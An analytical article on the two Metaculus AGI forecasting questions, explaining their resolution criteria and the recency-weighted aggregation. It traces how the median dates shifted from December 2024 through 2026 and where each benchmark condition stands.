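# Metaculus forecasts of artificial general intelligence, December 2024 to the end of 2025

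## The two questions and how Metaculus computes a date

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where volunteers assign probabilities to future events and are scored for accuracy once the outcomes are known. Since 2020 it has hosted two questions on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January of that year and is called the "weak AGI question" below. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August and is called the "strong AGI question". People who write about AI often quote the forecast for one of these questions as a single date. Those dates moved a good deal during 2025, the first full year of reasoning models (language models that learn, by trial and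 reward, to work through a problem at length before answering). How much such a change means depends on the wording of the questions and on how Metaculus calculates the date.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in 2015. Anyone can register for free. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025), a study of how Metaculus users predict the length of events, reports that the community has about 15,000 forecasters and that the site collects no demographic data on them. Roughly 1,500 people have forecast on each AGI question. Forecasters state their probabilities directly instead of buying and selling shares, as they would in a prediction market. The software combines these forecasts, leaving out bots unless a page is marked otherwise.

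On a question about a date, a forecaster enters a probability curve over possible dates. According to the Metaculus FAQ, one slider moves the curve's peak earlier or later, and others change its shape. A forecaster can also combine up to five weighted curves, for instance a tall one around 2028 for the case where current methods suffice and a low, wide one for the case where they don't. Both AGI questions run to about the year 2200, and forecasters can put some probability beyond that. They can revise their forecasts at any time, but they get a score only when the site's administrators declare the question resolved, which could take a long time for these two.

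The page then shows the community prediction, the site's combined forecast, as three dates. When 1,437 people had forecast on the strong question, these were 26 July 2027, 1 January 2032 and 9 April 2043. The middle date is the median, by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that the system would have arrived. The outer two are the quartiles, by which it gave a 25% and a 75% chance. People would report this forecast as "AGI in 2032", but it also gave a one-in-four chance of arrival before August 2027 and a one-in-four chance of a wait past April 2043. The forecast was lopsided, with the lower quartile about four and a half years before the median and the upper quartile more than eleven years after it. It put 2.7% of the probability later than 2199.

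### What a system has to do

For the weak question, a single system must:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
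- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

For the strong question, it must:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges set out to unmask the machine;
- assemble a complex model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, by robot from human-readable instructions;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across dozens of subjects;
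- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with its first answer to each.

The prediction market site Manifold has a mirror of the strong question, also titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, whose wording of the MMLU condition adds a minimum score of 75% on every subject. The tasks on the weak list should all be easy for a typical college-educated person, while each task on the strong list need only be one that some humans can do.

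Both questions require one "unified" system. According to the text on Manifold, the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test question, or to report its progress and name the parts while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to rule out four specialist programs under one label. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), from Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, made the same point about the weak question. It also judged the bar to be lower than full human-level intelligence but still impressive, because the four tasks are so different.

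The same system has to meet all four conditions, so the date depends on whichever condition is met last. The weak question stays open if a language model passes the exam, a game-playing program clears the Atari rooms and a third system fools the judges. A forecaster who thinks three of the strong conditions are practically met, but that robots will not be able to build the Ferrari until 2035, should answer 2035 or later.

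The strong question can resolve through a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. The last two routes don't strictly require anyone to run every test. The resolution date is the day the developers first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. A forecaster can therefore reasonably assign some probability to dates that have already passed.

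*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the strong definition is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of the field, so an AI that could do most remote jobs might still fail. It doesn't require long-running independent work or new scientific insight, so an AI could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs. Neither question's median is therefore a forecast of when AI will be able to replace most office workers, though readers often treat it as one.

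### From 1,500 curves to one date

Metaculus combines forecasts in a way that favours recent ones. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person, lines these up from oldest to newest, and numbers them, with n = 1 for the oldest. Each forecast then gets a weight of

w(n) ∝ e^√n

where e is about 2.718. On yes-or-no questions the site takes the weighted median of the probabilities. On date questions it averages the curves themselves, as Metaculus explained in its report on a 2025 tournament for forecasting bots, and the published median is the halfway point of that average curve. It is not the middle one of 1,500 personal medians. A forecaster's confidence therefore counts as well as their best guess. If the combined median stands at 2031, someone who is nearly certain of 2028 pulls it forward harder than someone whose own median is 2028 but whose curve trails off into the 2060s.

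Of the 1,581 forecasts, the one 80 places behind the newest has a little over a third of the newest one's weight, and one in the middle has less than a hundred-thousandth. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with N forecasters, about √N people must forecast or update to shift the result substantially, which here means about 40 people. This is consistent with the formula, which gives the newest 40 forecasts about 40% of the weight.

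The weak question offers a real case to work through. At one point Metaculus showed 1,531 forecasters on it and a median of 30 May 2027. By the time the count had reached 1,581, the median was 14 October 2026. Suppose that the fifty newcomers were the only people who touched the question in between. The weights of N forecasts add up to roughly 2(√N − 1)e^√N, so the share left to the older 1,531 is

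[(√1531 − 1) / (√1581 − 1)] × e^(√1531 − √1581) ≈ 0.984 × 0.531 ≈ 0.52

The fifty newcomers, 3% of the forecasters, hold the other 48%.

Because the newcomers have nearly half the weight, they don't need extreme views to move the date. A straight line between the old quartiles suggests that the older forecasts gave about a 40% chance of arrival by 14 October 2026. For that date to become the new median, the newcomers had to give it about 61% on average. So fifty somewhat more optimistic newcomers could have brought the median forward by seven and a half months while more than 1,500 other people left their forecasts unchanged. If all fifty were certain of arrival by some date, that date could become the median even if the older forecasts gave it only a 4% chance.

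In practice, some of the older forecasters will have updated during the same period, and an update makes a person's forecast count as new. The 48% share therefore belongs to the fifty people who forecast most recently, whether or not they are newcomers. If another fifty people arrive, the first fifty's share falls to about a quarter, so a jump after a big announcement can fade once people less excited by it add their forecasts.

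The median can also move without anyone changing their mind. Someone who forecast 2040 three years ago and still believes it loses influence each time another person enters a forecast, unless they "reaffirm" the old number. By default, Metaculus withdraws a prediction after 10% of the question's lifetime, which is 18 years on questions that stay open for about 180 years. Forecasts from 2020 are therefore still included in the count of about 1,500, but they have almost no weight. Far fewer people are setting the date at any given moment than the headline number of forecasters suggests.

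### Where the medians stood in December 2024

In 2020 the median forecast on the strong question was about 50 years away. By December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a fall from 50 years to five. This slightly overstates the fall, because 2031 was at least six years away in December 2024.

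The median forecast for the weak question had fallen earlier. It was 2036 in February 2021, when Astral Codex Ten wrote about it, and January 2026 in July 2023, according to *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), a news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The same item says the 2023 date was about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020, which implies that the median was then near 2051. If so, about fifteen years of that drop had occurred by February 2021, well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The earliest forecasts deserve some caution, though, because a new question has few forecasters and a handful of them can move the median a lot.

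The usual objection to these forecasts is that the people who make them may be a skewed sample. 80,000 Hours suspects such a selection effect, because people who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus seem to be unusually interested in AI and may expect AGI sooner than equally able forecasters would. It compares them with 33 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on political questions, who took part in a forecasting tournament in 2022. Using the same definition of AGI, the superforecasters' median answer gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, about two decades later than Metaculus's 25% date in December 2024.

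Selection can't explain all of that gap. The superforecasters answered before the release of ChatGPT, which led many people to shorten their estimates, and some of their predictions about the growth of computing power for training had already proved wrong. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record and much more knowledge of AI, gave about 28% by 2030 when it answered in 2023. In these comparisons, people who are more interested in AI give earlier dates, but they also tend to know more about it, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of interest from that of knowledge. Without demographic data on Metaculus users, nobody can simply check how unusual they are. The recency weighting probably makes this problem worse, because it gives the most weight to people who forecast most recently, and people who follow AI news closely are more likely to forecast in the week of a big release.

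The argument for trusting the community prediction is its track record. Metaculus reports that the prediction, treated as a single user, has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Metaculus staff members Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred checked 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found an average Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The AI result is only modestly better than guessing, and clearly worse than the community's 0.108 on questions of all kinds that resolved in 2021. The staff members suspect that AI questions are harder than most. The community did better on 88 questions with a number or a date for an answer, with an error of 0.096, on a comparable scale, against 0.172 for spreading the probability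 evenly over the whole range.

This is decent evidence that the crowd knows something about AI, but much weaker evidence that it can predict when AGI will arrive. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred themselves write that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any specific one. 80,000 Hours adds that skill at forecasting current events may not carry over to a radically new event years away. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Until questions like these two resolve, there is no direct way to check whether the people answering them are good at it.

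## How the median dates moved after o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the Olympiad results

Both medians moved earlier in the first two months of 2025, had begun moving later by July, and ended the year at later dates than they started it. The strong question's median moved from 1 January 2032 in late December 2024 to 4 April 2030 in February, then to June 2033 by the end of October. The weak question's median moved from 30 May 2027 to 14 October 2026, then to 21 November 2027 by mid-November. Both medians moved earlier again during 2026, and in early December the strong question's median was 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in February 2025.

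Most of these readings come from stored copies of Metaculus's pages, and a few from people who noted the number down. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the strong question's median at the start of 2025 and in late January 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the strong question's page as it stood on 15 March 2026. Longterm Wiki also keeps a blog post of 4 February 2025 that reports the median as around the middle of 2030. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an explainer for general readers, gives both medians for July 2025, but only to the year.

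The table gives the quartiles in brackets where they are known.

| Date of reading | Weak AGI question | Strong AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| 22 Dec 2024 | 30 May 2027 (29 Oct 2025 to 30 Jan 2031) | 1 Jan 2032 (26 Jul 2027 to 9 Apr 2043) |
| Start of 2025 | – | Jul 2031 |
| No date, probably early 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (10 Sep 2025 to 5 Oct 2029) | – |
| 4 Feb 2025 | – | mid-2030 (28 Dec 2026 to 27 Mar 2039) |
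| 22 Feb 2025 | – | 4 Apr 2030 (10 Oct 2026 to 18 Apr 2038) |
| 2 Mar 2025 (or 30 Dec 2024) | 14 Oct 2026 (1 Sep 2025 to 8 May 2029) | – |
| Jul 2025, day unknown | 2027 | 2033 |
| 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 Dec 2025 to 9 May 2030) | – |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (9 Jan 2026 to 5 Jun 2030) | – |
| 25 Oct 2025 | 27 Sep 2027 | May 2033 |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
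| 16 Nov 2025 | 21 Nov 2027 | – |
| Late Jan 2026 | – | Nov 2033 |
| 15 Mar 2026 | – | Sep 2032 |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (11 Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (20 Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) |
| 26 Oct 2026 (or 26 Jul 2026) | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 to 1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |
| 6 Dec 2026 | – | 15 Apr 2030 |

A stored copy may show an older state of the page than its date suggests, so the dates in the first column need some care. Several copies also have two conflicting dates, though something on the page usually shows which is right. For example, one record dates the last strong reading to August 2025, but that copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* links to a blog post from 10 November 2026. One of the two dates for the weak reading of 21 November 2027 is 30 September 2025, but that copy shows 567 comments, two more than the copy from 30 October.

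The most important conflict is over the date of the copy showing the weak question's earliest median, 14 October 2026, with 1,581 forecasters. Fifty people had joined the question since 22 December, over eight days if the copy dates from 30 December 2024 or ten weeks if it dates from 2 March 2025. The March date is much more likely because the strong question gained only one forecaster a day, 62 in total, between 22 December and 22 February, but a rush of newcomers just after o3 can't be ruled out.

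### o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, along with its scores on two tests where earlier models had made little progress. One was ARC-AGI-1, a set of small visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% using 172 times as much computing power. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, noted that GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In a statement that Willison (2024) reposted the same day, he concluded that people would have to revise their whole sense of what AI can do.

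OpenAI had trained the model on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, though the scores come from a separate set that the organisers keep back. More importantly, customers never got this version. When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from the one tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* calls the December model "o3-preview" and says its runs used close to the maximum resources on the benchmark. The December scores were therefore evidence of what OpenAI could do with a great deal of computing power per puzzle, not of what a product could do at a normal price.

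The other test was FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The next-best model had solved 2% of them. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said o3 could solve over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computation spent on each answer. Epoch AI later tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%, as Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reported. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, dates those results to 18 April, two days after the release.

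The 25% could still have been accurate despite the later 10%. OpenAI had probably used more computing power than the released model gets, and Epoch AI had meanwhile enlarged the problem set from 180 to 290. Even 10% was about five times the previous best score, though that comparison ignores the change of problems.

Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had paid for 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch also conceded that it had not communicated this clearly enough. That access is another reason to be cautious about a score OpenAI measured itself, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

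In hindsight, the dispute was about a few months of progress. The best FrontierMath score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts.

People who updated their Metaculus forecasts in January and February 2025 had only o3's December scores to go on. The copies of the Metaculus pages from 22 December, two days after o3 was announced, may not reflect even those scores, since a page can lag and most forecasters don't revise within a weekend. That day's copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows a median of 1 January 2032 for strong AGI, which also matches the "50% by 2031" that 80,000 Hours reported for December. That date is best treated as the median from before o3's announcement.

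From there the strong median moved about six months earlier, to July 2031, by the "start of 2025". Wiblin reported that figure a year later and didn't give the exact day of the reading. It is the only reading of the strong question that may fall between o3 and the next big release. If it does, o3 moved the strong median only modestly at first.

### DeepSeek-R1

The next big release was R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. R1 changed people's views of who could build such models and at what cost, but it didn't extend the frontier, because o1 was the predecessor of o3.

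DeepSeek let anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and use them commercially. It also described its training method, while OpenAI had kept its own secret. The method mainly has the model make many attempts at problems with checkable answers, then reinforces whatever led to correct ones. A version trained this way, without any worked examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from a demanding American high-school competition.

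DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $60 for o1. The training cost of under $6 million quoted in newspapers covered only the final training run of the base model, not the earlier research, the staff or the purchase of the chips. The lesson for AGI forecasters was that other laboratories could copy the reasoning method within months, and that more of them would now be working to improve it.

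The median dates recorded after R1 put AGI sooner than any others that year. The strong median was around the middle of 2030 on 4 February, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed 4 April 2030 on 22 February, 21 months earlier than the strong date in December. If Wiblin's July 2031 figure predates R1, about 15 months of that shift came after R1.

The shifts in the median dates after R1's release cannot all be credited to R1, because forecasters were still absorbing o3 and heads of AI companies were making unusually bold public predictions in the same weeks. No dated reading of the median makes it possible to separate R1's effect from o3's.

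A rough check using the weak question suggests the opposite. An undated copy of the Metaculus question shows a median of 11 December 2026 with 1,554 forecasters, which places it between the December copy, with 1,531, and the probable March copy, with 1,581. The median moved 170 days as the first 23 newcomers joined and 58 days as the next 27 did. If people joined at an even pace, the count reached 1,554 around 23 January, three days after R1 appeared, when three quarters of the move had already happened. A burst of newcomers after either announcement would shift that estimated date by weeks.

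AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions about AI progress in 2025 from 421 people, both before and after o3 was announced. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the day R1 was released, so any difference between its early and late answers can reflect o3 but hardly R1. Its questions were about markers such as scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, so the answers can't be converted into a date for AGI.

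### The turn, and the Olympiad

There are no readings from the spring, but by July both dates had moved later. On 18 July, Metaculus showed 2 May 2027 for the weak question, six and a half months later than in March. For the strong question, *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives a July forecast of 2033, around three years later than in February. This is weak evidence because it comes from a secondary source and gives only the year, but it agrees with the May 2033 date on the October copy. If it is right, almost all of the strong question's move to a later date happened between late February and July.

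On Metaculus, the dates had started moving later by mid-July at the latest, before the two events that people most often associate with that summer. In the usual account of the year, as Wiblin gives it, people brought their dates forward in early 2025 and pushed them back "in the second half". That may describe the mood in the AI industry better than it describes the Metaculus forecasts.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini Deep Think. Both systems solved five of the six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI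 Forecast Ledger, 2026) grades well-known predictions about AI. Of the five forecasts it has settled, it counts only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal by 2025. The four it counts as misses include the prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The second event was OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August. Expectations were high enough that Metaculus hosted a question on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days that GPT-5 was AGI. The question resolved "no".

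The median on the weak question barely moved across the Olympiad results and the release of GPT-5. On 31 August it was 19 April 2027, 13 days earlier than on 18 July, while the lower quartile had moved 12 days later and the upper quartile 27 days later. Only eleven more people had forecast, too few to shift the result much by themselves, although existing users may also have updated. The Olympiad may have moved the date earlier and GPT-5 moved it back by the same amount, and there is no reading from between 21 July and 7 August to rule that out. The simpler interpretation is that neither event had moved the forecast much by the end of August. Neither question requires a gold medal in mathematics, so even someone very impressed by the result had limited reason to change their answer.

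The weak median then moved clearly later. By 25 October it was 27 September 2027, more than five months later than at the end of August. On 30 October it was 17 October 2027, and by 16 November it was 21 November 2027. In the eleven weeks from the end of August, the median moved 216 days later, nearly three days for every day that passed.

This retreat looks less serious when measured by the wait than by the date. The weak question's median was 2.4 years away before o3, 1.6 in March, 1.8 in July, 1.6 at the end of August and 2.0 in November. Its date was therefore later in November 2025 than in December 2024, but the expected wait was shorter. Some drift in the date is normal as months pass without a qualifying system.

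The median for the strong question did move further away on both measures. It was 7.0 years away before o3, 5.1 in late February and 7.6 at the end of October. Wiblin calls the change over the year a 2.5-year extension, from July 2031 to November 2033. The extension is more than three and a half years if measured from the February low, and less than two if measured from the median before o3.

### The readings of 2026

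The latest date in the table is November 2033, the strong median Wiblin quoted in late January 2026. By mid-March that median had moved earlier, to September 2032. On 20 June Metaculus showed February 2033 for the strong question and 23 June 2028 for the weak one, which is the latest date in the table for the weak question.

Both median dates then became much earlier. In the next copy, the weak question's median is 3 September 2027 and the strong question's is 8 November 2030, more than two years earlier than before. Some records date this copy to 26 July 2026 and others to 26 October 2026. The weak question had gained 65 comments since 20 June, after gaining 50 in the previous seven months, a jump that is less extreme if the later date is right. If the copy is from October, the weak question's lower quartile, 23 September 2026, had already passed, which the resolution rules allow.

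On 6 December 2026, the strong question's median was 15 April 2030, almost the same date as in February 2025, but it was now 3.4 years away instead of 5.1. The range had also narrowed. The quartiles were eleven and a half years apart in February 2025, nearly seventeen in October 2025, and about eight and a half in the last copy that includes them, from July or October 2026. After October 2025, the upper quartile moved the most, from June 2045 to October 2036.

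A third Metaculus question gives some idea of how to interpret the strong question's median of 2033. Forecasters estimate how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI system and the first superintelligent one, meaning an AI far more capable than people. On 30 October 2025 their median answer was 32.8 months. Adding that to the weak question's median gives July 2030 for superintelligence, three years before the strong question's median for the first general AI system. This is a rough estimate, because medians don't add exactly and only 332 people had answered the third question, against about 1,800 for the strong one. Still, forecasters who took both definitions at face value would be unlikely to expect superintelligence first, unless they thought that some of the strong question's conditions, such as having a robot build a model car, would lag behind advances in intelligence.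 On the copy from July or October 2026, the same sum gives January 2030, ten months before the strong median.

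## The tests that went out of date: the Loebner Prize, Montezuma's Revenge and others

The robot-built model car is one of eight conditions in the two definitions, and most of the other seven have gone out of date since 2020. Some became easy for ordinary chatbots, and others are hard to check because the contest behind them has closed or because nobody has much reason to run the test. The table shows where each one stood in late 2026.

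| Question | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test of the Loebner Silver type | Contest last held in 2019; GPT-4.5 passed a much shorter test in 2025 |
| Weak | Winograd schemas, 90% | Very likely within reach of any leading model |
| Weak | SAT mathematics, 75th percentile | GPT-4 had the score in 2023; the old limit on training data was hard to check |
| Weak | Montezuma's Revenge, 24 rooms | Specialised programs did well from 2018; a 2026 attempt with a general model is open to dispute |
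| Strong | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | No accepted pass |
| Strong | Model car | No accepted demonstration |
| Strong | MMLU, 90% average | Leading models have the score |
| Strong | APPS, 90% at first attempt | Probably within reach, but laboratories rarely report it |

### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chatbots, and none ever won its silver medal. In the 2018 final, four judges questioned four bots and four people over four rounds. In each round a judge had 25 minutes to exchange messages with one bot and one person. A bot needed to fool half the judges to win silver.

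Even a bot that imitated a human perfectly would miss the medal in nearly one contest out of three. If no judge could tell the difference and each one guessed, the bot would fool at least two of the four with a probability of 11/16, or about 69%. This makes it hard to say what passing such a test "reliably" means in the weak question.

The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it. In 2021 a Metaculus user opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. By December 2024 Metaculus had resolved the question as ambiguous, presumably because the prize no longer existed. The weak AGI question can still be resolved without the prize because it requires only a test of the same type, which anyone could stage.

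In May 2023 a LessWrong user called hold_my_fish argued in *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* that the prize was the hardest of the four weak conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can spend the rest of the conversation on it, whereas an exam's questions are fixed. On a website where people guess whether they are chatting with a human or a bot, an unpractised judge could usually expose the bots of the time within two minutes, and a Loebner finalist faced 100 minutes of expert questioning in all. Metaculus gave a 25% chance at the time that a system would meet all four conditions by July 2024. hold_my_fish found it hard to imagine how that could happen, and no system had done so by that date.

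Two years later, AI had passed the short version of the test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then pick out the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a humanlike character, 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. GPT-4.5's result is well above the half that a silver medal required, but these judges were students and paid online participants, and they had a fifth of the time that a Loebner judge had. Commenters on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market that requires a test of at least two hours, also objected that the test was too short. One of them still took the result as strong evidence that AI could pass the full version already or very soon.

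A longer test also brings out problems that have little to do with intelligence. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a bot which knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem human. A judge can also recognize a commercial model by asking how to make a chemical weapon and getting a refusal with a lecture. A developer could probably train a version that feigns ignorance and doesn't lecture, but has little commercial reason to. The question requires somebody to build such a system, so it could stay open for years after the necessary ability exists.

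It is also somewhat unclear how expert the judges have to be. Metaculus's administrators have used old Loebner transcripts, in which judges gave the bots Winograd-type puzzles, to interpret the condition. That favours judges who know where machines tend to make mistakes, and makes the five-minute result a weaker substitute.

Forecasters expected it to take a few more years for an AI to pass the hardest kind of Turing test. In October 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, from 175 forecasters. That was about a year and a half after the weak AGI median at the time and four years before the strong AGI median. If the forecasters on this question and the strong AGI question thought alike, the Turing test was not what kept the strong AGI median in the 2030s. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed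 by 2026?* closed with a 60% community prediction from 791 forecasters and was still unresolved in December 2024.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 platform game in which the player explores an underground pyramid full of traps. In most Atari games, a program that presses buttons at random soon scores by luck and can learn from it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get down several ladders, over a gap and past a rolling skull to reach the first key, and loses a life with a single slip. A random player almost never gets that far, so the program has nothing to learn from, a problem researchers call sparse reward. Penalising the program for dying can make it learn even less, because it may conclude that not exploring is safest.

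*Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reports that the best earlier program averaged 11,347 points and finished the first level in one of ten tries. Their program, Go-Explore, records the places it has reached, goes straight back to a promising one, and explores from there. It averaged 43,763 points without built-in knowledge of the game, according to the scores collected on HyperAI's *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Montezumas Revenge*. Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020, is better known because it beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, but it scored only 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge.

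Neither program comes close to settling the weak question. The question's limit of 100 hours of play is about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second, and these programs trained on billions. The first version of Go-Explore also returned to earlier places by loading saved positions, which a player with a joystick can't do. The programs also couldn't have met the question's other three conditions.

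After Go-Explore, researchers mostly moved on to other problems. In early 2021, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked what the best score by a program without built-in knowledge would be two years later. The median forecast was 1.08 million. The question resolved at 43,791, which was the score of an updated Go-Explore and the lowest value forecasters could choose. The 35 forecasters seem to have assumed that people would keep trying to beat the record.

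Forecasters may also have been too optimistic about learning speed. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about a program that needs less than 30 minutes of play, 1/200 of what the weak AGI question allows. In August 2025 its median was 28 February 2026, more than a year before the median for weak AGI, and by November it was 29 April 2026. Only about 60 people had answered. Taken at face value, their forecasts imply that some other part of the weak AGI definition would delay weak AGI.

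In early 2025 the essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* described a trial of Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using a web browser. Instead of the Atari game, the author used a small home-made platform game, meant to be about as complex as Montezuma's first level and redesigned so that Operator could make out the objects. Operator worked out an unexplained grappling tool by itself, but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up. It finished after about ten minutes of play and several hints from the author, who concluded that the original intention of the Atari condition was now satisfied, but admitted that the real game's visuals and controls were far beyond Operator. The trial is decent evidence that a general model could make and revise plans in an unfamiliar game, but little evidence that the same model could get through 24 rooms of a game that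 requires well-timed jumps.

In September 2026 Joey Krug tried the real game with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and doubted whether the run met the detailed requirements. The system has to learn the game from the screen image and the standard controls. A modern model has probably read walkthroughs of the game, so it is unclear what counts as learning it. If the model can also write and run programs, a strict judge would want to confirm that it never read the game's memory or went back to a saved position. The requirements were written when the obvious candidate was a program that started out knowing only which buttons it could press.

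GPT-6 Astra's completion of a different game makes it more plausible that general models now have the necessary skill. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had it play the whole of Portal, a 3D puzzle game, in 24 hours. The run took 3,336 tool calls (separate actions through outside software) and would have cost $571.18 at list prices, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. In November 2025, 18 Metaculus forecasters had predicted that an AI would first beat the sequel, Portal 2, in May 2029. That date now looks late, though the two games aren't equally hard.

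The weak question was still open in the latest copy of Metaculus's page, which dates from either July or October 2026. A July copy would predate Krug's attempt, while an October copy would mean the attempt had not resolved the question within its first few weeks.

### Winograd, the SAT and Mollick's tally

The other two conditions for weak AGI cause less argument. On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted that AI had met three of the four. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. He discussed the count again on 10 March, this time citing a post by Stefan Schubert, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

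The tally fairly shows how far AI had come, but it reads the question too generously. It lists three models, while the question requires one. Its Turing test entry relies on the weaker, shorter kind of test. The Winograd entry probably names the wrong model too. GPT-3 scored close to 90% on the original puzzles, but OpenAI reported only about 78% for it on WinoGrande, the larger and more robust set, and 87.5% for GPT-4. Current models very likely score above the threshold, so this affects when the criterion was met more than whether it was met.

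GPT-4 reached the required SAT score in 2023, at around the 90th percentile. People disputed the requirement that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A commenter on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet that every current language model had seen SAT questions, and that nobody would bother to remove them to satisfy Metaculus criteria. Laboratories also rarely disclose what they train on, so an outsider could hardly have confirmed that a model met the requirement.

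### The strong question's conditions

The strong question also combines exams that models now pass with demonstrations that nobody has arranged. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 90.8% on MMLU in January 2025, just above the required average. On APPS, the model gets one attempt at each problem, and its program must pass every test case. Laboratories now mostly report results on newer programming tests, so the evidence on this condition is indirect, though current models do well on harder tasks.

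The Turing test and the car-assembly test in *When will the first general AI system be devised* both need someone to organise an event, but one successful demonstration is enough for each. Metaculus's administrators must judge the Turing test to be well designed, and the robot can assemble an equivalent of the Ferrari kit. The question was still open on 6 December 2026.

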